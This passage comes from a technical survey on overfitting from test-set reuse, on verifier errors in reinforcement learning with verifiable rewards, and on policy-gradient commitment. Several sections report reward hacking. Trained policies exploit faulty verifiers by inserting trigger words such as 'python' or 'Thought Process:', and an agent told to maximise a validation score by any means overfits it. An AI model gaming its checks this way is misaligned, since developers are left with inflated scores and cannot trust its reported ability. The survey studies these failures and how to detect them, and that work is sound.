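The researchers demonstrated the method on synthetic data. The training and holdout sets each had 10,000 examples with 10,000 random features, and a coin toss decided each example's label, so no classifier could beat 50% accuracy on new data. A simulated analyst picked the features that correlated most strongly with the label in the training set, dropped any whose correlation in the holdout set was weak or had the opposite sign, and combined the rest into a simple classifier. With 500 features selected, the classifier scored over 63% on both sets. The analyst had used the holdout set to filter the features one at a time,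 and the small chance correlations that remained added up, as they do in the voting attack.

When the same analyst could consult the holdout set only through Thresholdout, the reported accuracy was off by no more than about 4 points, the size of the threshold. In a second version, 20 features carried a weak signal, enough for the best possible classifier to reach about 61% accuracy, and the analyst could still find a good classifier using Thresholdout. These runs used parameters below the values the proof requires, so they show the method working outside its guarantee on one kind of data.

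Thresholdout's main weakness is its budget. Nakkiran and Błasiok point out in *The Generic Holdout* that an analyst who proposes many overfitted hypotheses soon makes Thresholdout unusable. Their alternative reports only whether a hypothesis passed on the holdout set. It can reject exponentially many false hypotheses, provided that the analyst stops after a few have passed. This may suit reinforcement learning better, because a policy trained repeatedly on the same questions may well score higher on them than on new ones, and almost every checkpoint would then use up some of Thresholdout's budget.

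### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions, where participants mainly need to know their best score so far. The organizer chooses a step size, say 1 point. If a new submission beats the participant's previous best by more than the step, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise it repeats the old best, whether the new submission was slightly better or much worse.

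This blocks the voting attack because a participant learns nothing from most random sheets. A score can rise by a full point at most 100 times, so a participant receives few new scores however often they submit. Blum and Hardt proved that the error of the best reported score grows at most in proportion to (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3), which rises very slowly with the number of submissions k. They also proved that no method can do better than √(ln k/n) in the worst case.

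The right step is hard to choose in advance, so they also offer a version that sets it from the data. This version reveals a score only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the paired difference between the two submissions. The test is lenient, since an equally good submission would pass about 15% of the time, and the proof doesn't cover this version. In a simulated attack on 4,000 labels, it kept the bias small while the bias of an ordinary Kaggle leaderboard grew quickly.

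They then replayed 1,785 real submissions by 200 teams to a Kaggle competition on photo quality. The Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle, with a few swaps among the top ten. This shows that using the Ladder does little harm to the ranking, but the competition had seen little overfitting for it to prevent. The replay also shows that ranks near the top can mean little. After a correction for multiple comparisons, only the submissions in eighth and ninth place differed significantly from the leader.

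The Ladder protects against one participant at a time. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that someone with several accounts can get around this protection, and that the number of test items needed to maintain it grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Teams that share a benchmark and tell each other their results pose a similar problem.

Blum and Hardt suggest that the Ladder may also explain why reusing a test set causes so little trouble in ordinary practice. Researchers who use a test set only to check whether a new model scores well above the previous best are following the Ladder without knowing it.

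### Fresh images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested how much years of reuse had damaged two image-classification benchmarks. They followed the original procedures to collect 2,000 new test images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, then retested a wide range of models on these images. Some of those models appear below.

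| Benchmark | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best model tested | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | Best model tested | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

Every model did worse on the new images, but later models lost less accuracy than earlier ones. If the drop came from researchers tuning their models to the old test images, the later models should have lost the most, because they had the longest history of tuning behind them. Each additional point of accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test corresponded to 1.69 points on the new one, and each additional point on ImageNet to 1.11. The order of the models hardly changed.

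The researchers concluded that the new images were probably a little harder. They assembled three versions of the new ImageNet test, which differed in how reliably crowd workers had matched each image to its category. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test for one version and 2.1 points higher for another. Small differences in how people clean the data can therefore have a larger effect on scores than a decade of reuse apparently had.

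Recht and colleagues acknowledge that if reuse had lowered every model's score on the new test by about the same number of points, the ranking and the gains would look just as good. Detecting such a loss would require new images from exactly the same source, and the researchers could only imitate the original collection. The ranking was also less stable at the top, where scores were close. The ImageNet model that ranked fourth on the original test, 0.4 points behind the leader, came first on the new one, and the original leader came third.

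### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle competitions offer a cleaner comparison because the organizers normally split one test set at random into a public and a private part. Participants see their public scores throughout the competition, and their private scores determine the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 classification competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Even among the highest-scoring submissions, the effect was typically below one percentage point of accuracy.

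Thirty-four of the competitions used plain accuracy. In most of these, the average difference between public and private scores was within 2 points, and about as often negative as positive. The five with larger gaps all had very small test sets or a split that wasn't random. The researchers suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting.

The evidence is less reassuring about individual winners. Averaging over all submissions dilutes the winner's luck, since most submissions were far from winning. A finer statistical test also found more discrepancies than chance would produce in several of the largest competitions, and the evidence for this was strongest in the top tenth of submissions.

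The optimizer's curse would predict small effects for tests of this size. On 10,000 items, the standard error of a score is at most half a point. Even the best score among 1,000 equally good submissions with independent errors would be only about 1.6 points too high on average. The Kaggle results are therefore consistent with the decision analysts' account and show that many popular tests were large enough to keep the curse small.

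Overfitting does occur when someone tunes hard enough to a public score. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle challenge on detecting the Higgs boson, with close to 2,000 participants. The team that led the public leaderboard had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score, and it finished eighth. Small tests are also a concern. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organizers of ARC Prize, a reasoning competition, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024, and they then acknowledged a risk of overfitting. Even if all 10,000 entries had been fixed in advance, the one-round bound would be 25 points.

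### Rankings and similar models

Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, argues that benchmarks have worked in spite of such flaws because their main scientific product is the ranking of models, more than the measurement of any one model. The ImageNet replication fits this view, since scores fell by more than 10 points while the order of the models barely changed. A developer choosing a checkpoint also needs only the order. But the replication covered models up to several tens of points apart, and neighbouring checkpoints may differ by less than one point.

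The order is stable partly because similar models tend to fail on the same items, which cancels much of the noise in a comparison. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, versus the 62% expected if their mistakes had been independent.

For two equally good models, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(d/n), where d is the proportion of the n items on which exactly one of them is right. On 1,000 items, the standard error is 1.2 percentage points if the models are as similar as those Mania and colleagues measured, and 1.9 points if they make mistakes independently. Mania and colleagues also calculated how many models researchers could test on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images while keeping every score within a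 point of its true value, with 95% confidence. The ordinary bound allows about 257,000 models chosen in advance. Accounting for similarity raises the number about fourfold, and an additional assumption about how the models share mistakes raises it to 100 million.

They also trained 320 CIFAR-10 models with randomly chosen settings, saved ten checkpoints from each, and kept the 1,235 checkpoints that were at least 50% accurate. These checkpoints also agreed with one another much more often than chance would explain.

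Language models benefit less from this effect when they sample their answers, unless the developer averages several attempts at each question. If two copies of the same model each have a 50% chance of answering any question correctly, they will agree, in this sense, on only half of the questions.

### When software does the searching

Much of the evidence from 2019 concerns people, who test candidates much more slowly than automated search does. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined programs that search for good training settings and found no overfitting to the validation data in about 60% of runs. Searches that used accuracy as their score tended to be more prone to overfitting than those that used log loss, which also accounts for how confident each prediction was.

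*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) studied AI agents that do machine-learning research. A Claude-based agent repeatedly edited training code, trained a model and requested its score on a validation set, for up to several hundred rounds. Across eight datasets, the validation scores stayed close to scores on held-out data that the agent never saw. The researchers then replaced the scores with a single bit indicating whether the agent's latest model was a new best. On the held-out data for all eight datasets, agents given only this bit did as well as agents given the full scores, or slightly better.

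One explanation for the lack of overfitting is that successful strategies are simple. A second agent, with no access to the validation set, received a summary of the first agent's strategy that was at most 32 tokens long. It matched the first agent's performance to within 5% at 38 of the 41 points where the first agent had set a new record. Such a short summary has little room for details about particular validation items.

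The result depended on how the agents could use the data. When the researchers gave them the validation examples themselves and told them to maximize the score by any means, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result at 38 of 102 such points. The second agent could not reproduce those gains. The validation sets were also large, with at least 5,000 examples for seven of the datasets and 5 million tokens of text for the eighth.

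Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report less reassuring results in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*. They let a language model propose up to eight changes to a classification program in each of 200 rounds, and reused the same 2,000 or 10,000 examples to decide which changes to keep. When they checked the accepted changes on fresh data, up to 20.7% were not improvements.

Their own method, REUSE, accepted none of these false improvements. It reveals to the language model only which change was accepted, if any, and requires stronger evidence as the number of possible histories grows. Suppose the test has 2,000 examples, and a changed program and the current one differ on 10% of them. By the researchers' formula, the smallest improvement REUSE can reliably detect is about 2.7 points in the first round and about 6.9 points in the hundredth, after five accepted changes.

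Bertran and colleagues measured how far the final scores drifted from true performance, while Sun and colleagues checked each small step. A search can accept many worthless changes and still end up with a good program, because they do little harm. REUSE's final programs performed within 0.04 points of those from the best competing methods. A company that only wants a good model may therefore not mind the errors, but up to a fifth of the changes would mislead a researcher who wants to know which ones helped.

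### What carries over to checkpoints

Picking once among saved checkpoints is a one-round choice, as long as the selection set played no part in training. Training would have produced the same 20 checkpoints whatever their scores, so 20 is the right number to use in the bound. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) notes that the developers of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, already did this, keeping the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy and reporting its score on the same data. If k counts every checkpoint in the planned run, stopping early because scores have started to fall doesn't change the calculation, since it only leaves out later checkpoints and doesn't alter the earlier ones.

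The choice becomes adaptive once a score affects what the developer trains next. Suppose a developer trains five runs of 20 checkpoints and starts each run from the winner of the previous one. This produces 100 checkpoints, but different winners would have led to different runs, so about 3.4 million checkpoints were possible. On 1,000 items, the bound is 6.4 points for 100 fixed checkpoints and 9.7 points for the adaptive sequence. If the developer also uses the individual scores to change the reward or the training questions, the number of possible histories grows much faster.

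A developer can easily adopt the main protection by looking only at whether a new checkpoint clearly beats the best one so far. Bertran and colleagues warn of another weakness in the guarantee for language models, which may have memorized validation items during their earlier training on text, and limits on feedback can't undo that.

No mechanism can make a 30-item test informative. If REUSE compared eight new checkpoints with the current model in its first round, splitting the error budget evenly between its two calculations, it would accept a checkpoint only if that checkpoint correctly answered at least 11 questions the current model got wrong and missed none the current model got right. That is a lead of 37 percentage points, far larger than the real differences between neighbouring checkpoints. A looser rule would accept more checkpoints, but many of them would be ahead because of luck.

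These methods also can't remove luck in the training seed. They keep a test score close to the true quality of the developer's checkpoint, so if that checkpoint came from a lucky seed, the training recipe will still look better than it is.

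## The view that random reward errors mostly slow learning

Thresholdout and the Ladder protect the scores that developers use to pick a checkpoint. The rewards used to train the checkpoint also contain errors, and several million rewards are too many to check by hand. Research on noisy rewards suggests that these errors matter less than one might expect, because accidental rewards tend to cancel out over a long run. However, a verifier mistake that the policy can learn to trigger becomes more frequent as training goes on.

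### Why accidental rewards can cancel

A verifier's false-positive rate (FPR) is the proportion of wrong answers it rewards, and its false-negative rate (FNR) is the proportion of right answers it rejects. Its true-positive rate (TPR) is the proportion of right answers it rewards, or 1 − FNR.

Suppose a verifier errs at random on a quarter of right answers and a quarter of wrong ones. A single reward is weak evidence that an answer was right. But over 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the verifier rewards about 75 of the right ones and 25 of the wrong ones, and chance typically changes that difference of 50 by only about 6. With four times as many answers, the difference grows to about 200 and the chance variation to only about 12.

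This view holds only if the errors are random, meaning that their probability depends only on whether the answer is right. A policy then can't earn more mistaken rewards by changing how it writes.

### The size of the learning signal

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, calculated how such errors affect GRPO, the method that compares each rollout with others on the same question. Let p be the proportion of wrong answers that the policy gives to a question. The average reward is

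q = (1 − p) × TPR + p × FPR

Each reward is 1 or 0, so the standard deviation of the rewards is σ = √(q(1 − q)). GRPO subtracts the average reward and divides by σ. A right answer therefore has an average advantage of (TPR − q)/σ, and a wrong answer has one of (FPR − q)/σ. Subtracting the second from the first gives

advantage gap = (TPR − FPR) ÷ σ = J ÷ σ

Statisticians call J Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that rewards right and wrong answers equally often. Rad and colleagues then work out how p changes as training continues. In the simplest version, with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer, each step changes p by about

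−η × (J ÷ σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Every other factor is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is above 0, wrong answers become rarer and the policy learns. If J is 0, the rewards give no direction and the policy drifts. If J is below 0, wrong answers earn more than right ones, and training makes them more common until accuracy collapses.

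With both error rates at 25%, J is 0.5. When the policy answers half the questions correctly, σ is 0.5 with or without the errors, so the gap is 1 instead of 2 and the policy learns half as fast. Rad and colleagues therefore estimate that a verifier with J = 0.5 needs about twice as many steps. The delay is longer when most answers are right or most are wrong. When 90% are right, the errors also raise σ from 0.3 to 0.46, and the gap falls from 3.3 to 1.1.

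According to the equation, if the policy starts at 20% correct, the noisy run needs about 2.3 times as many steps as a clean one to reach 90% and about 4.5 times as many to reach 99%. A developer with a fixed budget may have to stop training before the noisy run catches up, and so end up with a worse model.

Many developers also penalize the policy for moving far from its starting point. In Rad and colleagues' analysis, this penalty makes the policy settle at an intermediate accuracy that depends on J. Verifier errors then slow learning and also lower the final accuracy, no matter how long training lasts.

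### Random errors in code training

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to write Python programs. They reversed the verifier's verdicts at random, with a different pair of error rates for each setup, and trained five models per setup for 1,410 steps. The table shows how many of the 594 validation problems the models solved on the first attempt, scored without the added errors.

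| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 12.8% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changed where the theory predicted, and a slightly negative J was enough to ruin the model. The evidence that noisy runs eventually catch up is weaker, because none had done so when training stopped, and Rad and colleagues leave open whether longer runs would have.

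False positives do more harm than false negatives at the same J. *Rate or Fate?* links this to how quickly the last errors disappear late in training, but that part of the theory predicts better results for the verifier with no false negatives, which did worse. The advantage gap explains this better. When 13% of answers are right, a verifier that rejects 70% of right answers gives few rewards, so σ is small and the gap is about 1.5. A verifier that accepts 70% of wrong answers rewards nearly three-quarters of all answers, and the gap is about 0.7. The formula assumes large groups of rollouts. With the experiment's groups of eight, the gaps are about 0.75 and 0.60, still larger for the verifier with false negatives.

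### How many flipped rewards a model can tolerate

*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) is widely cited as evidence that training can tolerate random reward errors. The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and, with a fixed probability, reversed every reward for a question, so that its wrong answers earned 1 and its right answers 0. With 40% of questions flipped, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 5% to a peak of 72.02%, while training with correct rewards reached 75.85%. At 50%, where J is 0, training failed.

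The small loss is surprising, since flipping 40% of questions lowers J to 0.2. Lv and colleagues suggest that wrong answers often contain useful reasoning, so rewarding them helps somewhat. They also trained a model without checking its answers, rewarding it instead for using 40 phrases such as "we know that". Its accuracy peaked at 70.21%, then declined as the model kept going over its reasoning until it ran out of space for an answer. Most of the rise from 5% evidently required little information about which answers were right. The 72% is therefore weaker evidence that training can extract a faint signal from noisy rewards.

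The tolerance also depends on the model. When Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 30% of questions, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MATH-500 fell to zero. J was 0.4, so the theory predicts slower learning, not collapse. Lv and colleagues attribute the collapse to the model's weak reasoning, which was also evident in its poor results with correct rewards. One possible mechanism is that a model that rarely answers correctly gives training little to reinforce, and the random part of the updates damages the model before the useful part can accumulate.

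Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured smaller effects with more repetitions. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems. In some runs they reversed all the test results for randomly chosen groups of rollouts, drawing new flips each time a problem recurred. The clean runs had an average validation reward of 0.890, where 1 means that every program passes every test. With up to 20% of groups flipped, the average stayed within one point of that, and at 30% it was 2 points lower. The estimates are imprecise because there were only 90 validation problems. At 20% flips, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

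Flipping rollouts separately did more harm than flipping whole groups together. With a 10% flip rate, the final reward was 0.883 when whole groups were flipped, 0.863 when rollouts were flipped separately, and 0.852 when individual test results were flipped, compared with 0.884 in the clean runs. J is 0.8 in all three noisy cases, so the error rates alone can't explain the difference, though the two finer kinds of noise had only two runs each.

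Random reward errors can do more than slow learning because of how advantages are calculated. If an error reverses the rewards of a whole group, every advantage changes sign, so with a flip rate of f the average update is (1 − 2f) times the clean one, or 80% of it at a 10% flip rate. If all eight rollouts in a group are right, their rewards are equal with or without the flip, and training learns nothing from them. But if an error reverses only one of the eight rewards, that right answer gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38. When each reward has a 10% chance of being reversed, 57% of all-correct groups contain at least one reversal, and these groups can produce a strong, random update when they should have had no effect.

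Lv and colleagues had assumed the opposite, that flipping the rewards of single outputs would only slow convergence. They used PPO, an older method that compares each rollout with a second network's prediction instead of a group average, so the two results may not conflict. Other training choices also matter. *Checking the Checkers* describes experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues in which independent flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Those runs had a fixed length and a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but they lacked GRPO's usual limit on the size of each update. Restoring the limit recovered about 6 points in a short test.

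### When the answer key is wrong

Many real errors are repeated consistently, though random flips are a convenient model of noise. If the answer key for a question is wrong, the verifier makes the same mistake each time the question appears. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) argue that earlier claims that training tolerates noise don't apply to such errors, and that some of those claims rested on faulty data.

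Zhu and Kang examined a dataset from earlier work in which every reference answer was supposed to be a mistake made by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but 8 of the first 20 they checked were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and sometimes the checking program had missed that two expressions were equal. Using GPT-5 and manual checks, they removed 16.4% of the data and kept 12,769 problems with wrong reference answers.

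The same model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 after training on these problems than after training on correct keys. It scored 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC, another mathematics competition. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Averaged over the benchmarks, the gap grew with the proportion of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%. With half the keys wrong, five training methods, some designed to cope with noise, all finished 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO with correct keys.

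A wrong key does more than weaken the signal, because it rewards some wrong answers and never the right ones, which makes J negative for that question. Repeating the question reinforces the same error, and these wrong keys were answers the model already tended to give. During training, the model earned 149% more reward on the wrong keys than on the correct ones. Its accuracy still didn't collapse as the theory predicts for a negative J, probably because a model can learn something useful, such as how to present an answer, even from a question with a wrong key.

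The model did worse when Zhu and Kang replaced the answer keys with random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, finishing 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting level. Answers rarely match such a key, and a lone match in a group of 16 receives an advantage of about +3.9. Training therefore strongly reinforces the few accidental matches, although Zhu and Kang didn't establish that this caused the decline.

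They also studied human errors. They found and corrected mistakes in 372 of 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries. Across five models, training on the original examples gave 5.7% to 12.1% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones. This is a severe case, with 62% of examples wrong, and the 1.5-point loss at 10% is probably closer to what would result from a carefully checked dataset. But the results show that long training doesn't average away errors in the answer key.

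### Models that improve with random rewards

If J is 0, the rewards carry no information about correctness and training should have no direction. This fits two of the experiments above, in which Lv and colleagues' model failed to learn at 50% flips and Rad and colleagues' model gained only 0.6 points. But in the 2025 *Spurious Rewards* experiments by Shao and colleagues, training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, according to *Checking the Checkers*. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely vanished on the newer AIME 2025 problems.

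Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, the limit GRPO puts on each update. A typical rule stops rewarding an increase once a word's probability reaches 1.2 times its old value. A word with a probability of 0.1 can reach that limit, but a word with a probability of 0.9 cannot, because 1.2 times 0.9 is more than 1. Random rewards may therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to write. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that was reasoning in the style of computer code, which happened to work well on these problems.

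*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains from spurious rewards to memorized test questions. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems word for word after seeing the first 60% of each, while Llama-3.1-8B managed 3.8%. On a benchmark that the model couldn't have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers inside the model that seem to switch it from reasoning to recalling memorized answers. However, it counts a question as leaked if the model got it right only after training, which assumes part of its conclusion.

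*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) gives a different account. It reports gains in other model families, which memorization by Qwen can't explain, and finds the clipping effect too small to be a learning signal. Clipping under random rewards instead makes the model's outputs less varied, which can help a model that is already strong. The paper also argues that Qwen2.5-Math had not seen its training questions. The model could still have memorized test questions, though, and the studies used different models, prompts and clipping rules, so the cause of the gains remains unsettled.

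All of these explanations can hold even if random rewards carry no information about which answers are right. The J result describes the information in the reward, but a model can also improve because training brings out something it already had. A higher score after training is therefore poor evidence that the verifier works. A second run with random rewards would help show how much of the gain came from the verifier, and *Checking the Checkers* recommends including one.

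### Errors that the policy can exploit

*Checking the Checkers*, which two independent researchers published in October 2026, compares 58 studies of verifier errors. It concludes that an error's effect on training depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce it. Systematic errors depend on a property of the answer, such as its format or a particular word. A systematic false positive becomes exploitable when the policy can produce that property often enough for training to reinforce it.

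Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and exploitable errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two models to add and subtract decimal numbers, which a program can check exactly, and added one kind of error at a time to the verifier. Both models initially got about a fifth of their answers right, or slightly fewer. After up to 500 training steps, the researchers used the exact verifier to score the models on 500 new problems.

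| Error added during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rewards a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rewards every answer within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Rewards every answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Rewards every answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

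The random errors usually lowered scores by a few points, though OLMo3-7B lost 13.5 points when half of its right answers went unrewarded. The exploitable errors lowered scores much more. With the "python" error, the models learned to write Python-like code, which they could not run, and then gave an arbitrary number as the result. At the start, an honest attempt earned the reward about a fifth of the time, while any answer containing "python" always earned it.

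This collapse would not have been predictable from J. The faulty verifier still rewarded every right answer, so its true-positive rate was 1 and J could not fall below 0. Rad and colleagues assume in their model that all wrong answers are equally likely to be rewarded. Here the verifier always rewarded one type of wrong answer and never rewarded the others, so training could replace right answers with the rewarded wrong ones.

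The initial error rate is also a poor guide, because the error rate rises as the policy learns to exploit the verifier. When the verifier accepted any answer within a set distance of the right number, the share of wrong answers it rewarded rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. After that, almost every rollout earned the same reward and learning stalled. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right number rewarded fewer wrong answers at first but led to worse models.

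Whether a policy finds a reward error depends on what it already tends to write. Egashira and colleagues also made the verifier reward three-word phrases. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of OLMo3-7B's answers before training, and rewarding it reduced the model's accuracy to 2%. "Let me verify" appeared in only 5.9%, and a model trained with that error reached 89% accuracy, nearly as high as with clean training. Answers with either phrase were initially somewhat worse than average, so the main difference was how often early training could reinforce them. A model that had already learned to follow instructions never wrote "python", and the error that ruined the other models did not harm it.

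How reliably the verifier makes an error also matters. When it rewarded "python" only half the time, the models didn't exploit the error and learned almost as well as with no error. Honest attempts probably began to earn more reward on average before the rare word could become common in the models' outputs.

*Checking the Checkers* lists similar failures with verifiers that nobody had deliberately broken. In one study, a language model acting as the verifier tended to approve answers that began like careful reasoning, and 94% of the trained policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". Incomplete unit tests for Python problems had a milder effect, inflating the training reward by 8.4 points but changing held-out accuracy by only 0.2. The policy hadn't learned to exploit the tests' systematic errors, and the proportion of wrong programs they accepted didn't grow over 800 steps.

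The evidence covers a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and few trained a model with more than 32 billion parameters. A more capable policy might find triggers that these models missed.

### What a fresh test can detect

Luck doesn't carry over to held-out questions, but the verifier's errors do. If a policy's true accuracy is a, its expected score on any fresh set is

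expected score = FPR + J × a

With random errors, FPR and J are the same for every checkpoint, so a better checkpoint still has a higher expected score as long as J is positive. But the errors make checkpoints harder to compare. If J is 0.5, a true lead of 2 points appears as 1 point, and a developer needs about four times as many questions to detect it.

When a verifier's error is exploitable, the false-positive rate depends on the policy. A policy that writes "python" in every answer would get 100% from the faulty verifier on both the selection set and the held-out set, so the measured inflation would be zero, although the exact verifier gave the trained Qwen model 0.6%. A developer who chose checkpoints by the faulty score would pick the one that exploited the error most. More questions, repeated attempts and limits on test-set reuse wouldn't help, because they only make the estimate of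 the faulty score more accurate.

Detecting the problem requires a verifier that makes different mistakes, such as a stricter set of tests or a person who reads a sample of the answers. A second language model may make too many of the same mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study in which the errors of nine leading models overlapped so much that their nine verdicts were worth about two independent votes. Another check is to reword the answers without changing their content. When researchers did this with answers from a policy trained against a model that scores each reasoning step, 43% of the policy's gain in reward disappeared.

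Egashira and colleagues also used the exact verifier for some training steps. Using it for one step in ten was enough to rescue most of the stalled runs, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it every second step. In most cases the models kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct answers.

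## Whether training locks in lucky outcomes

Accidental rewards cancel out over a long run only if training keeps sampling the alternatives. Rad and colleagues found that the average update improves a policy whenever the verifier rewards right answers more often than wrong ones, but a single run gets only the updates its own samples produce. If a policy happens to try a mediocre action first, and the reward makes that action so likely that the policy never tries a better one, later rewards can't correct the mistake.

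Theorists study this problem with bandit problems, in which a policy repeatedly chooses among the same actions and receives a reward after each choice. A language model that can solve a question in two ways faces a similar choice, although each of its actions is a long text.

### How a policy can commit too early

In *Beyond variance reduction* (2020), Chung, Thomas and colleagues describe "committal" behaviour, in which a policy quickly becomes almost certain to repeat whatever it did first, good or bad. They attribute this to a feedback loop in which a bad update worsens the policy, which then collects the samples for the next update.

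A case with two actions shows how this happens. The better action always pays 1 and the worse one always pays 0.7. The policy gives each action a score and chooses it with a probability proportional to e raised to that score, a rule called softmax. Both scores start at zero, so the odds are equal. One training method, the natural policy gradient with importance weighting, changes only the score of the action that the policy has just sampled:

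new score = old score + learning rate × reward ÷ probability of the action

Dividing by the probability compensates for the policy sampling some actions rarely, so the update is correct on average. The first step raises the better action's score by 1 and the worse action's by 0.7, on average.

Suppose the learning rate is 1 and the policy samples the worse action first. That action's score rises by 0.7 ÷ 0.5, or 1.4, which raises its probability to about 0.80. If the policy samples it again, the score rises by another 0.87 and the probability reaches about 0.91.

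The plain softmax policy gradient moves the policy toward a sampled action more slowly, because its updates shrink as the policy becomes more certain. It multiplies the reward by the probability of not choosing the sampled action and raises that action's score by the result. With two actions, it lowers the other score by the same amount. The table shows the worse action's probability if the policy keeps sampling it.

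| Times in a row the policy has sampled the worse action | Natural policy gradient | Plain softmax policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 80.2% | 66.8% |
| 2 | 90.7% | 76.2% |
| 5 | 98.9% | 87.7% |
| 10 | 99.97% | 93.3% |

With the natural gradient, the better action's remaining probability eventually halves at each step. These probabilities add up to a finite total, so the policy may never sample the better action. Multiplying the chances of missing it at each step shows that this happens in about 33% of runs. Including runs that sample both actions, about 42% end up on the worse one. With the plain gradient, the better action's probability falls only in proportion to 1/t after t steps. Those probabilities add up to infinity, so the policy is certain to try the better action eventually.

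The natural gradient's updates are right on average because a late sample of the better action produces a very large correction. For instance, after two samples of the worse action, one sample of the better action would raise the better action's score by 10.7. But a run that never draws such a sample misses the correction.

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, prove the general result that, with positive rewards, the natural policy gradient has a positive probability of settling on any given action, including the worst. The plain softmax gradient converges to the best action in probability, so the chance of a noticeable shortfall tends to zero as training continues. In these theorems, each action gives the same reward every time, so luck enters only through which actions the policy samples.

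Mei and colleagues also show a trade-off between speed and reliability. Without outside information about which action is best, a method can be guaranteed to reach the best policy only if its shortfall shrinks no faster than 1/t, so a faster method must sometimes fail. Using a fixed number of samples per update instead of one doesn't remove this trade-off.

Chung and colleagues measured such failures in 100 runs of 200 steps, with two actions that paid 1 and 0. They added 1 to every reward, so even the action that paid 0 gained probability whenever the policy sampled it. At three increasing learning rates, 5%, 14% and 22% of runs settled on that action.

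One remedy Mei and colleagues develop is to train several policies and keep a good one. In the example with rewards of 1 and 0.7, the chance that five independent runs all end on the worse action is only about 1.3%. Selecting among training seeds helps here because the runs have reached different policies, so selecting among checkpoints of a single run that has already committed to one action would help much less.

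### How long the plain method can stay wrong

*Small steps no more* (2025) strengthens the guarantee for the plain softmax gradient. It proves that the method converges to the best action with probability 1 at any constant learning rate, even when rewards are noisy. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded and that no two actions have the same average reward. The shrinking updates keep the policy from becoming certain so fast that it stops exploring.

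But the guarantee concerns endless training, and real runs stop. Researchers measure the effect of slow learning by regret, the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best action. For two actions, *Does stochastic gradient really succeed for bandits?* identifies a learning-rate threshold proportional to the difference between their average rewards. Regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps if the learning rate is below this threshold, but can grow much faster, as a power of that number, if it is above.

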